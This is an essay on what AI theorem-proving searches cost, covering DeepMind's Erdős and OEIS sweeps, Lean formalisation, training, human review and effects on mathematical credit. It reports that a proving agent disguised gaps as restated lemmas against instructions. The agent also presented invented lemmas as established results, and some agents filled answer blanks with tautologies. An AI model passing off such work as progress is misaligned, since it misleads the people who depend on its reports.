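A pilot run can help set the spending limit per problem. Trying 100 randomly chosen problems with a limit of $50 each costs at most $5,000. If about 30 are solved, the collection resembles the OEIS set. If none are, the success rate at that limit is probably below 3%, but it could still be 2% or zero. The pilot also doesn't show how many problems could be solved with a larger budget.

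### Can partial proofs identify the promising problems?

A failed search leaves a partial proof, but DeepMind's experience suggests that it is hard to choose problems for the second stage by how far each proof got. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated partial proofs for a random sample of the problems that their system had failed to solve. The agent had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when explicitly told not to. In several other cases, the top partial proofs relied on lemmas that the agent had invented but described as established results.

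Such a file can look nearly finished because it compiles, may contain a dozen proved lemmas, and has only one gap left. Counting gaps, or calculating the share of subgoals AlphaProof has proved, would therefore favour some problems on which the system has made no real progress.

The same pattern also occurs in successful searches. In DeepMind's example for Problem 125, AlphaProof first proved three subgoals that were simple bounds, leaving one that was essentially the theorem itself. AlphaProof could finish the proof only after Gemini split that subgoal into smaller claims. Just before the split, the file would have been hard to distinguish from those of failed searches.

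The Elo ratings don't solve this either, because they rank partial proofs of the same theorem against one another. Partial proofs of two different theorems could both be rated 1,500 without being equally close to a solution. Comparing progress across problems would require raters to judge partial proofs of different theorems together, and those raters could miss the same disguised gaps.

Lean could help detect some of them. If short proofs derive the remaining lemma and the theorem from each other, the two are equivalent and the agent may only have reworded the question. The test would need some judgement, because an equivalent formulation is sometimes easier to prove. For invented lemmas, the software could run a separate search for a disproof or look for the supposed source in the literature.

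A mathematician can often learn more from examining the remaining gap than from an automated score. DeepMind's collaborators found failed attempts useful because Lean had already checked the rest of the argument, so they could concentrate on the open subgoals. In the 1,000-problem example, however, someone would have to look at 970 files unless the software first removed those whose only gap restates the theorem.

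The organisers can test any selection method by reserving some places in the second stage for randomly chosen problems. If they reserved 20 of the 100 places, they would expect to find fewer than one solvable problem among them at the assumed rate of about 4%, so a single sweep would expose only a very bad method. Pooling data from several sweeps would provide a better test, but only if the groups running them also publish their failed searches, including any partial proofs and the cost of each search.

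## What work and spending lie outside the inference bill?

The inference bill covers the computation from when the system receives a finished Lean statement to when it produces a finished Lean proof. People also have to write the statement, confirm what it means, look for earlier solutions and explain the proof before mathematicians accept the result as an answer to Erdős's question. The table covers these steps for DeepMind's Erdős sweep.

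| Step | Who does the work | What the cost grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Building Lean's library | Mathlib's contributors | The range of mathematics it covers |
| Writing and reviewing formal statements | Volunteers and DeepMind staff | Problems attempted |
| Searching for proofs | AlphaProof Nexus | Problems attempted |
| Checking what a solved statement means | DeepMind's experts, Bloom, readers of his site | Proofs found |
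| Looking for earlier solutions | DeepMind's experts, readers of Bloom's site | Proofs found |
| Rewriting Lean proofs in ordinary language | Six of the paper's authors | Proofs written up |
| Training the models | Google | The number and size of the models |

Only the search for proofs appears in the figure of a few hundred dollars, and even there the failures are missing.

### Writing the questions in Lean

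Volunteers and DeepMind staff had written the 353 statements before the sweep began, so the inference bill excludes that work. *Formal Conjectures* reports that six Lean experts audited the repository's set-up and initial problems before its first release. Contributors have since added 2,144 test statements, which are small facts that should hold if a definition is right, and 608 statements that develop new definitions for general use. Together these make up more than a third of the repository. Some problems need concepts that Mathlib lacks, so the repository also holds 251 files of extra definitions and lemmas, which contributors gradually move into Mathlib.

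Mathlib is a much larger free resource for anyone who proves theorems in Lean. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, report that it contains more than 124,000 definitions and 255,000 proofs. Volunteers do part of such work unpaid, and companies and research funders pay for some of the rest. For example, two of the main Formal Conjectures authors had support from a British public research council and from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation.

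Writing and reviewing the 353 statements might have cost about $79,000 at ordinary wages, assuming two hours to write each one, one hour to review it, and $75 an hour. That is about $8,800 for each of the nine statements that the system solved, not far below the $11,800 of inference per solved statement in the scenario where every search costs $300.

The whole amount should not be attributed to a single sweep, however, because other groups can use the same statements. Epoch AI took 50 of its 68 benchmark problems from the repository, and Adamczewski reused all 492 of DeepMind's OEIS statements. The statements also help check results found elsewhere. When Alpöge announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, the repository already contained a formal version of it, and a Lean proof using that version of the conjecture confirmed the result.

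AI has made new statements easier to write, but reviewing them still takes an expert. Contributors wrote the early statements by hand, while most of the recent submissions come from people using AI tools. Epoch AI used AI to write the 18 statements that its benchmark lacked, and in September it was still looking for specialists to check them.

### When the statement is wrong

Problems 125 and 741(i) show how a system can settle a question that nobody meant to ask. Both concern "density", and the first Lean versions used natural density. A set's natural density is the limit, if there is one, of the fraction of the numbers up to N that belong to the set as N grows.

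For many sets, the fraction of numbers up to N that belong to the set never settles as N grows. Numbers with an even number of digits make up 91% of the numbers up to 9,999 but only 9% of those up to 99,999, and the fraction keeps swinging between these levels. The set therefore has no natural density. Its peaks approach 10/11, called the upper density, and its troughs approach 1/11, called the lower density.

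Problem 741(i) asks whether one can split a set so that the sums from each part keep a positive density. With natural density, a set is already a counterexample if, in every split, the sums from at least one part have density zero or no defined density. The agent disproved this version and later proved the upper-density version, so correcting the statement changed the answer from no to yes.

The answer to Problem 125 was no in both the original and corrected versions, but the second result is more informative. Under natural density, a no could have meant only that the fraction of numbers covered by the sums does not converge. The corrected version concerns lower density, which the agent proved to be zero.

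Lean correctly accepted the proofs of the first versions because they proved the statements in the files. Before the intended results could be proved, someone had to notice the ambiguity, a contributor had to rewrite each statement, and DeepMind had to pay for another search.

Sometimes only the person who posed a problem can say what it means. Tsoukalas and colleagues used the agent on problem 57 from the mathematician Ben Green's list, and it settled a version about real-valued functions. Green then told the team that he had meant complex values. The agent couldn't solve that version at first. After numerical calculations suggested a counterexample, the team wrote a Lean statement about it, and the agent proved that it works.

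#### Errors that other runs exposed

When Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on open statements, it found short disproofs of several that were faulty. A quick disproof of a famous conjecture is usually a sign that something is wrong with the file. These are some of the defects that they list:

| Problem | What was wrong with the Lean statement |
|---|---|
| Smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions | It left out a standard condition about separating points, which let in pathological spaces as counterexamples |
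| Erdős 507, on the areas of triangles between points | It allowed negative areas and triangles that use the same point twice |
| Erdős 566 and 567, on networks | It counted edges, but the source asks about vertices |
| Green 16 | It asked for a single number to fit every N, although the answer depends on N |

When a question asks for a value, the Lean file leaves the answer blank, and an agent can fill it with the definition of the quantity it is supposed to find. The theorem then amounts to "the maximum equals the maximum", which Lean accepts. Moalla and colleagues do not count such proofs as solutions.

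Of the 291 errors that contributors to Formal Conjectures have corrected, at least 83% came from translating an accurate question into Lean incorrectly. The density errors seem to be of a rarer kind, because the original wording did not make clear which density Erdős meant.

#### Test lemmas and manual review

In the OEIS sweep, the agent first had to prove test lemmas about the opening terms of each sequence. If a sequence begins 1, 2, 5, 14 but the Lean definition starts one place too late and gives 2, 5, 14, the test fails and the system spends nothing on the conjecture. The test cannot detect an error in the Lean version of the conjecture, however. If the original concerns all prime numbers and the Lean version all odd numbers, the sequence still has the right terms and the test passes.

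DeepMind's reviewers therefore also read the solved conjectures, but not the ones the system failed to solve. Adamczewski considers sequences relatively safe because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. He still thinks some of the 492 statements are probably wrong. He used them without further validation, so the 147 that Claude Opus 4.8 solved may include faulty ones, which are probably easier to settle.

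An audit of another set gives some idea of how common errors are. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the audit covered 100 statements, half of them research problems with known solutions, and that 14 did not match their sources. Of those 14, seven were at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were too weak.

A faulty statement can raise the inference bill too. At $300 per search, the four unprovable statements alone could waste $1,200. Published averages may leave out this expense. The reported average for Aleph Prover, another AI system, is $73.98 per competition problem, but according to Moalla and colleagues that figure excludes attempts made before the benchmark's organisers corrected the statements.

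### What Lean's check leaves to people

DeepMind's earlier run with Aletheia shows how much checking Lean can spare mathematicians. They graded 200 answers and found 137 with flawed proofs, which Lean would have rejected automatically. Lean could still have accepted the 50 answers to misread questions if the formal statements had contained the same misreadings, and it could not have identified which of the remaining answers were already in the literature.

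Formal verification saves readers the most work when a proof is long. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. He had to repair the first version, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, reports that a formal proof had confirmed the theorem by 10 November 2026. Readers who want to know whether the theorem is true no longer have to work through those pages.

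People also have to check the software that accepts or rejects proofs. Adamczewski rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's OEIS proofs with Comparator, a newer alternative to SafeVerify. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. The recheck lowered the score from 147 to 144.

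Whether a result is new has to be checked separately. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics, says a research claim also needs a search for earlier work, attribution, clear exposition and expert judgement, among other things. Earlier solutions are easy to miss. Formal Conjectures has a fixed set of 100 supposedly open problems. Contributors have since marked 17 as solved, but three of those turned out to have been settled in the literature already.

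Explaining a proof also takes skilled people. Tsoukalas and colleagues credit five people with identifying problems and validating solutions, seven with contributing Lean statements, and six with writing proofs in ordinary language, helped by an agent's drafts. Several people did more than one job. If checking and writing up a single proof took a 40-hour week at $75 an hour, it would cost $3,000, ten times as much as a $300 search. DeepMind does not pay for all of this time, because Bloom, the readers of his site and, for papers sent to a journal, the referees also contribute. Tsoukalas and colleagues say they do not intend their dollar figures as a comparison between AI and human labour.

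### What a formal proof adds to the cost

Writing a proof in Lean takes extra work, though it saves work for readers. Epoch AI calls formalising a breakthrough "an entirely separate project, bolted on". The unit distance disproof, for example, grew from 18 pages to 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Mathlib lacked a deep theorem that the original could cite.

If we assume 15 tokens per line, 1.2 million lines contain 18 million tokens. Writing them out once, without mistakes, would cost $216 at Gemini 3.1 Pro's output price. With a $300 limit per search, that would leave $84 for finding the idea, reading Lean's messages and correcting errors. The longest proof that h1 produced in Moalla and colleagues' experiments had 7,124 lines.

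Automatic formalisation improved quickly during 2026. In May, Meta claimed in a paper to have translated 26 textbooks into Lean, but the result was full of errors. In early September, Anthropic announced that a large group of AI agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in about 13 million lines, and experts accepted the result. By 9 November, according to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic could do the same work in 30 hours.

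Fermat's Last Theorem is a good case for machine checking because its statement is short. A specialist can compare that statement with the Lean version and let the kernel check the 13 million lines. A textbook contains many definitions and theorems, and the Lean version of each has to match the original.

Other projects are formalizing the background mathematics that proofs like the unit distance disproof need. In November, the company Axiom Math announced formal versions of the Stacks Project, a huge textbook of algebraic geometry, and of the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages. While working on the classification, Axiom found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. If such work becomes part of a shared library, people writing later proofs can cite it instead of redoing it.

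Quanta Magazine gives running times for the Fermat project but no costs. At 15 tokens per line and Gemini 3.1 Pro's price, generating 13 million lines once would cost $2,340, and the agents must have produced far more text. Formalisation has become much faster, but for a large proof it can still cost more than a few hundred dollars. Looking for a proof in ordinary language first, then formalising only the arguments that seem right, can limit the expense. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle worked in this order on Erdős Problem 728.

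### Training and development

DeepMind had to train AlphaProof to prove theorems before using it as a tool. Hubert and colleagues report about 100,000 TPU days for generating its formal training problems and 80,000 for reinforcement learning, in which the network improved by attempting such problems. At $2.18 per TPU hour, the rate implied by DeepMind's estimate for AlphaProof's work on the Erdős problems, those 4.32 million hours would have cost about $9.42 million. This estimate is rough because the training chips may have had a different price.

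Kripner and Straka built a weaker open-source prover, NanoProof, with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing. It follows AlphaProof's search method, and its reinforcement learning took 45 hours on eight graphics processors. Given 16 attempts per problem, it solved 50.8% of a test set of Olympiad and undergraduate problems on which the best systems now score over 99%. Kripner and Straka say it is not yet good enough for Putnam problems.

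The price per problem excludes the cost of training Gemini, which Google has not disclosed. It also excludes the salaries of the people who built Gemini, AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus, and the cost of the experiments that led to the final designs.

How much any of this adds to the price of a proof depends on how many proofs share it. For AlphaProof's estimated $9.42 million, the shares would be:

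| Number of proofs sharing the cost | Share per proof |
|---|---|
| 9 (the Erdős statements) | about $1.05 million |
| 53 (with the OEIS conjectures) | about $178,000 |
| 10,000 | $942 |
| 1,000,000 | $9.42 |

Which costs to include depends on the decision. Someone with access to AlphaProof Nexus who is considering one more problem should ignore the training cost, because it stays the same whether or not they run the search. A company deciding whether to build such a system should include training, salaries and failed experiments, and spread them over everything it expects to use the system for. Charging all of AlphaProof's training to the nine Erdős proofs would make little sense, since DeepMind had already used AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad. The basic agent also proved all nine without AlphaProof, so a group that copies that agent avoids AlphaProof's training cost.

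Google sells access to Gemini, and the token price presumably covers part of the model's training cost. Adding a share of that training cost to a $300 token bill would therefore count some of it twice. But AlphaProof's $60 per problem is based on the cost of computing time and includes nothing for training.

Human work recurs with each problem, unlike these fixed costs. Someone has to write a statement of each new problem, check what each new proof means, and look for earlier solutions. The price per proof should include the expense of this work, even for someone who already has the system.

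### List price and the provider's own cost

Tsoukalas and colleagues priced Gemini's tokens at Google's public rates, but Google's own cost is what it pays for chips, buildings, electricity and staff. If running the model cost Google half the list price, a search priced at $300 would cost it $150, and the other $150 of a customer's payment would go toward training, other overheads and profit. If Google had set the price below its running costs to attract customers, the same search would cost it more than $300.

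The cost to Google also depends on whether the chips would otherwise be in use. If they would be idle, a search costs little more than the electricity. If customers are waiting for capacity, Google also loses sales, which brings the true cost closer to the list price. A university without its own copy of the model has to pay the list price in either case.

Moalla and colleagues report "API-equivalent" costs, meaning what the recorded tokens would have cost at public prices, and say that these are not what they actually spent. They ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on local machines, which did not record how much text the model had reread from its cache. To estimate a price, they worked out from the saved conversations how much it could have reread and applied DeepSeek's rates. The result, $1.08 per Putnam problem, is an estimate of a customer's bill and does not show what the local machines cost to run.

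## How might cheap proofs change the economics of mathematical research?

OpenAI said the tokens for the ten solutions it published in August 2026 cost roughly $2,000 in total, but it did not disclose how many problems it had tried. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge compared this figure to one PhD student's monthly stipend. DeepMind's few hundred dollars per problem could be compared in the same way, although Tsoukalas and colleagues write that they don't intend this comparison. Both token figures exclude the problems on which the search failed, and a salary also pays for work other than producing proofs.

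### A token bill in working hours

An expert paid an assumed wage of $75 an hour would work four hours for $300. A doctoral student on a stipend of $2,000 a month would work about 26 hours. Neither amount of time would normally be enough to solve an open problem.

Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, estimates that a mathematics paper takes about 0.37 years of full-time research. With 2,000 working hours in a year, that is 740 hours, or $55,500 at the same assumed wage. The gap between this and the cost of a machine proof depends on what the machine's price includes:

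| What the price covers | Cost | Hours of expert time at $75 |
|---|---|---|
| One successful search | $300 | 4 |
| One successful search, plus checking and writing up the proof | $3,300 | 44 |
| All searches in DeepMind's sweep, per solved statement | $11,800 | 157 |
| All searches, checking, writing up, and preparing the Lean statements | $23,600 | 315 |
| One paper by a mathematician | $55,500 | 740 |

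The machine rows assume, as before, $300 per search, a 40-hour week to check and write up a proof, and three hours per Lean statement. The machine is 185 times cheaper than the mathematician if we count only the successful search, but a little over twice as cheap if we count everything in the fourth row.

A solved Erdős statement also isn't always worth a paper. The proof for Problem 138 fits in a paragraph, and experts judged that none of the new answers from Aletheia, DeepMind's earlier agent, would make a paper on its own. If three solved statements equal one paper, the machine's cost per paper rises to $70,800 and the mathematician is cheaper. But for questions that specialists had tried and failed to answer, one paper's worth of effort may be far too low an estimate. Binder points out that Andrew Wiles spent seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem.

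The machines' cost advantage is much larger in Binder's own comparison. He estimated how many arithmetic operations went into solutions of well-known problems and converted them to dollars, at a rate that works out to about $4 per 10¹⁸ operations. Solving averaged $110 on the nine problems with usable data, and formalising a solution in Lean averaged $940 over 49 problems. The total is about a fiftieth of $55,500. But Binder counts only successful attempts, and he calls the estimates highly uncertain because AI companies rarely release the numbers he needed.

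Erdős offered cash prizes for some of his problems. The economist Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, notes that mathematicians also chose the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward. Binder estimates that solving one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, took $2.7 million of inference, though he treats it as an outlier. The prize would cover little more than a third of that cost. A company that spends this much presumably expects to earn it back in other ways, such as publicity or better models.

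### What else a salary pays for

Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking. In The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), Lauren Williams of Harvard University compares this to geology, where someone could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, but it's probably not an interesting question. Erdős had already picked the questions used in DeepMind's sweep, so its cost doesn't include the work of choosing them.

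Some of the most valuable mathematical work produces no famous theorem. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis gives an example from his own career. He made his name by proving the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, a classical problem in his field, but he considers the real innovation to be the language he developed in another preprint. The proof relied on a definition from that preprint, and the language later appeared in a 700-page book.

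Universities also pay mathematicians to train students, partly by giving them problems to struggle with. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, quotes a doctoral student at Brown University who worries that language models make it too easy to skip the struggle. The doctoral student says that someone who types in an exercise gets one answer straight away and loses the chance to look at the problem in several ways. A $300 search could likewise solve a thesis problem and give the university its theorem without the student learning how to find one.

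### Proof search as a research tool

Tsoukalas and colleagues argue that AI tools expand what mathematicians can do. Some of their best evidence comes from problems that mathematicians brought to AlphaProof Nexus one at a time, outside the sweep.

One was in optimisation theory and concerned an algorithm for problems in which one side tries to minimise a quantity while the other tries to maximise it. Earlier work had proved only a slow rate of convergence. The team left the schedule that controls the algorithm's steps blank in the Lean file, so the agent could search for a schedule and a proof together. The agent found a new schedule for which the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. Other researchers have since extended the result.

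In algebraic geometry, the agent solved two of the four open problems it tried, one of them well known and open for about fifteen years. Four problems are too few to establish a solve rate. But if specialists can pick problems that the system solves half the time, they would pay for an average of one failure per success, compared with 38 in the Erdős sweep.

The team also found some failed searches useful. The graph reconstruction conjecture is that any network with at least three points is determined by the full collection of smaller networks made by deleting each point in turn. The agent proved a variant for bipartite graphs. It could not prove a more ambitious statement about an algorithm for reconstructing the network, but its partial proofs helped the team find simpler versions of the conjectures.

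If a failed search teaches a mathematician something, charging its full cost to the eventual proofs makes them look too expensive. It is unclear how often this happens. The reports come from the system's developers and their collaborators, who did not measure the time saved. When the system is run on hundreds of problems, there may be nobody to read the failed attempts. Many of those that DeepMind examined had only restated the hard part of the problem as a lemma.

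### Judgement, checking and understanding

Cheap proofs speed up research only as far as its other steps allow. If finding proofs takes a share s of a mathematician's working time and that share drops to zero, output can grow by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − s).

If AI did all the proving, a mathematician's output could at most double if proving now takes half their working time, or grow tenfold if it takes 90%. They would then spend the whole working day choosing questions, checking results and explaining them.

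The mathematician Collas (2026) considers human understanding the product of mathematical work and calls theorems and proofs its "residue". In his view, AI is driving the cost of the residue towards zero and making it obvious that understanding was always the scarce part. Referees were already short of time in the spring. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Williams says that AI can produce convincing-looking arguments in which a mistake takes a long time to find, and Mark Sellke of OpenAI predicts that humans will go on choosing the problems "for a while".

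Some of these bottlenecks may not last. Formalisation sped up sharply during 2026, and Quanta Magazine now forecasts that AI will eventually formalise all of human mathematical knowledge. Choosing questions can also be partly automated. In 1996, a program called Graffiti generated a conjecture about networks that AlphaProof Nexus later proved, though people still decided that it was worth proving.

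Understanding is harder to delegate, because a formal proof can establish that a theorem is true without anyone knowing why. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's October papers could use them in many new ways, some of practical value. He adds that AI might take over this work too, if people are happy to let it. In *A beginning for mathematics*, the mathematician Litt (2026) expects AI's rapid progress to continue for at least another year and argues that the profession needs a radical rethink. He wants its institutions to deepen human understanding as AI changes how research is done.

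### Famous problems as benchmarks

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September, contains a declaration by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems and could speed up real mathematical study, but object to companies using such problems as a benchmark. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

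The medallists argue that famous problems mattered because solving one used to be a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution over many years, until it reached textbooks. AI can produce the solution without that process. The medallists describe problem-solving as only a "tool and proxy" for understanding and warn that mass-producing true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground". They also say companies often announce solutions too hastily to isolate the new methods or cite earlier work.

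Sang-il Oum, who leads a discrete mathematics group at Korea's Institute for Basic Science, criticises in particular the practice of attacking many problems at once and solving a few. He worries that it will cut off the field's young shoots and leave a wasteland, 정 reports.

A related concern is the supply of good problems. Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), writes that people are mining fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Binder ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of papers mention them. Mathematicians resolved about 1% of the top 300 each year between 1975 and 2025. Almost a third were resolved in the six months or so from May 2026, which would have taken more than 25 years at the old rate. Binder notes that solving the interesting problems can leave a field with little to do, as happened to invariant theory after David Hilbert's work.

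A solved problem can also lead to new ones. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that within days of OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May, related techniques had solved other important problems, and that within weeks human mathematicians had substantially improved the result.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works for Google DeepMind, predicts that the medallists' objections will look weaker over time. He agrees with them that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before, as when mathematicians accepted computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups is already more than any one person can fully absorb. He says it may take a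 community of mathematicians to interpret an AI's proof, as it does with some human proofs.

However, someone would have to pay the specialists who interpret the proofs. A proof that cost $300 to find could occupy several of them for months, and a company that only wants to show what its model can do has little reason to fund them. DeepMind did better than the medallists describe, since its team wrote up proofs in ordinary prose. Its nine statements were also not famous, so Oum's complaint fits the sweep better than the medallists' does.

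### Open problems as common property

Some mathematicians think nobody should be able to reserve an open problem. András Juhász of the University of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the profession should protect people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but should not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. He sees the goal as enlarging public knowledge, whether the discoveries come from humans, AI or both.

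The Association for Human Mathematics took the opposite view in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it wrote. It also accused OpenAI of ignoring an advisory group of mathematicians who had said that leading AI companies should not test advanced problems on internal models. Aaronson was unconvinced, and imagined G. H. Hardy questioning Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician, about who had asked him to prove all those strange identities. But Aaronson still wants mathematicians to hold AI companies to account.

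Open problems are common property, so one person's cheap attempt at a problem can be costly for someone else working on it. Suppose a doctoral student has spent six months on a problem, at a stipend of $2,000 a month, and a stranger runs a $300 search with a 10% chance of solving it. If the student loses all credit for the six months whenever the search succeeds, the expected loss is 10% of $12,000, or $1,200, which is four times what the stranger pays.

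Mathematics still gains a proof, perhaps years earlier than it would have otherwise. The student loses the credit because it goes to whoever finishes first, so changing how credit works could reduce the harm without reserving problems for anyone. Unless that changes, the student's safest response is to keep quiet. Tao writes that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first, which gives researchers a reason not to share promising directions.

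### Publishing and hiring

In *Open problems, open mathematics*, Auffinger (2026) reports that several colleagues have told him they will no longer post their work on arXiv, the main mathematics preprint server. He has also seen trainees publish rushed papers because they feared that others could quickly carry out strategies outlined in earlier work. He now advises his own students to be extra careful about sharing unfinished research. These are one mathematician's observations, but they fit the incentives he describes, in which proofs are getting cheaper while the rules for giving credit stay the same.

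Auffinger points to biology for a possible remedy. Under the Bermuda Principles, which date from the Human Genome Project, researchers were expected to make their DNA sequences public quickly. The later Fort Lauderdale Agreement was meant to combine openness with recognition for the people who produced the data, and it gave funding agencies responsibilities too. Auffinger doesn't know what the equivalent for mathematics would be, but he wants openness to be a reasonable choice for people who are still building a career.

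Theoretical computer science is close to mathematics, and one of its leading conferences, STOC, has already changed some of its rules as an experiment. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

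The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November 2026. AI may not account for all of the increase, but every extra paper takes up reviewers' time. If each submission gets three five-hour reviews and reviewers' time is valued at $75 an hour, reviewing it costs $1,125, almost four times as much as a $300 proof search. The additional 865 or so papers would take about 13,000 hours to review, worth nearly $1 million. Conferences don't usually pay their reviewers, so this expense doesn't appear in any budget.

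Hiring committees also can no longer tell from a long list of theorems how much a candidate understands. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty. Committees would consider any of a candidate's works from before July 2026 but no more than three later ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. The limit would remove much of the benefit of producing many papers cheaply, but the tests would take more of the committee's time.

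### Who can pay for a sweep?

Most mathematics departments could afford a single $300 search. At that price, a sweep the size of DeepMind's would cost about $106,000, enough to pay a $2,000 monthly stipend for more than four years. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on its attempts at 68 problems, which would cover the same stipend for about nine years.

OpenAI's October release was larger still. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the unsuccessful attempts cost the same, trying about 4,000 problems cost $400,000 to $4 million. That is a small part of a large AI company's research budget, but few mathematicians could get a grant to cover it.

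People who can't afford a sweep can still use published results like DeepMind's, because a proof only has to be found once. But they have no say in which problems get tried, and they often can't study how the system found its proofs. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of OpenAI's October proofs came with the prompts. The mathematician Jim Portegies told Scientific American that tech companies often keep key details private, and that DeepMind took more than a year to publish AlphaProof's methods in a peer-reviewed journal.

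The Leiden Declaration, a 2026 statement by mathematicians on AI, calls for investment in public computing as an alternative to companies' systems, according to The Next Web. The mathematicians who organise the First Proof benchmark planned to focus its second round, in June, on publicly accessible models because most mathematicians can use them.

#### Volunteers

Left to Solve spreads the cost of a sweep over many people. The site lists 57,410 open problems, 1,939 of them already stated in Lean. Volunteers connect AI agents that run on their own machines, and a result counts if it passes a proof checker. At one point the site showed 75 agents working on 71 problems. Donations pay for the checker and hosting, and volunteers pay for their own agents.

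The site also has a "graveyard" that records every attempt handed back and why it failed. Later volunteers can use this information, which company announcements usually leave out, to avoid repeating the same search. Since volunteers choose their own problems, the results will not give a reliable success rate for the collection.

#### Eureka

Universities have also begun to offer proof search directly. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a free service that runs on a supercomputer at the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Users submit a Lean file with gaps and get back a completed one. The service uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model that anyone can download, and a separate checker confirms that the statements have not changed. If a search ends without a proof, a new one can start from the saved file. These restarts raised the share of problems proved in tests from 83.4% to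 94.2%.

The costs below are what the tokens would have cost at DeepSeek's off-peak prices, including failed attempts:

| Test set | Kind of problem | Proved | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | Undergraduate competition | 670 of 672 | $0.17 |
| 2026 Olympiad | School competition | 5 of 6 | $2.56 |
| StochBench | Graduate probability | 354 of 450 | $0.21 |
| VERINA | Checking computer programs | 188 of 189 | $0.06 |
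| NTP4VC | Checking computer programs | 585 of 600 | $0.10 |

The harness is open source, so a group with its own computers can run the whole system. The public version is still at an early research stage. It is free to use, but users need an approved account because US taxpayers fund the machines through the National Science Foundation, and the centre decides who gets access.

None of these tests used open problems, and the model was told that each statement was provable. Missing definitions in Mathlib also seem to be a major obstacle. On StochBench, 93 of the 96 unsolved problems involved objects that Mathlib doesn't define, so some of the money for wider access might be better spent on extending Mathlib than on more computing.

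Ganguly and colleagues report spending 27% of their $307 total on the 116 problems that Eureka never solved, or about 72 cents per problem. At that rate, 353 failed searches would cost about $250, less than DeepMind typically spent on one success. A university could easily afford that, but the searches might not solve anything. Gemini 3.0 Flash, whose tokens cost several times as much as DeepSeek's, proved none of DeepMind's nine statements.
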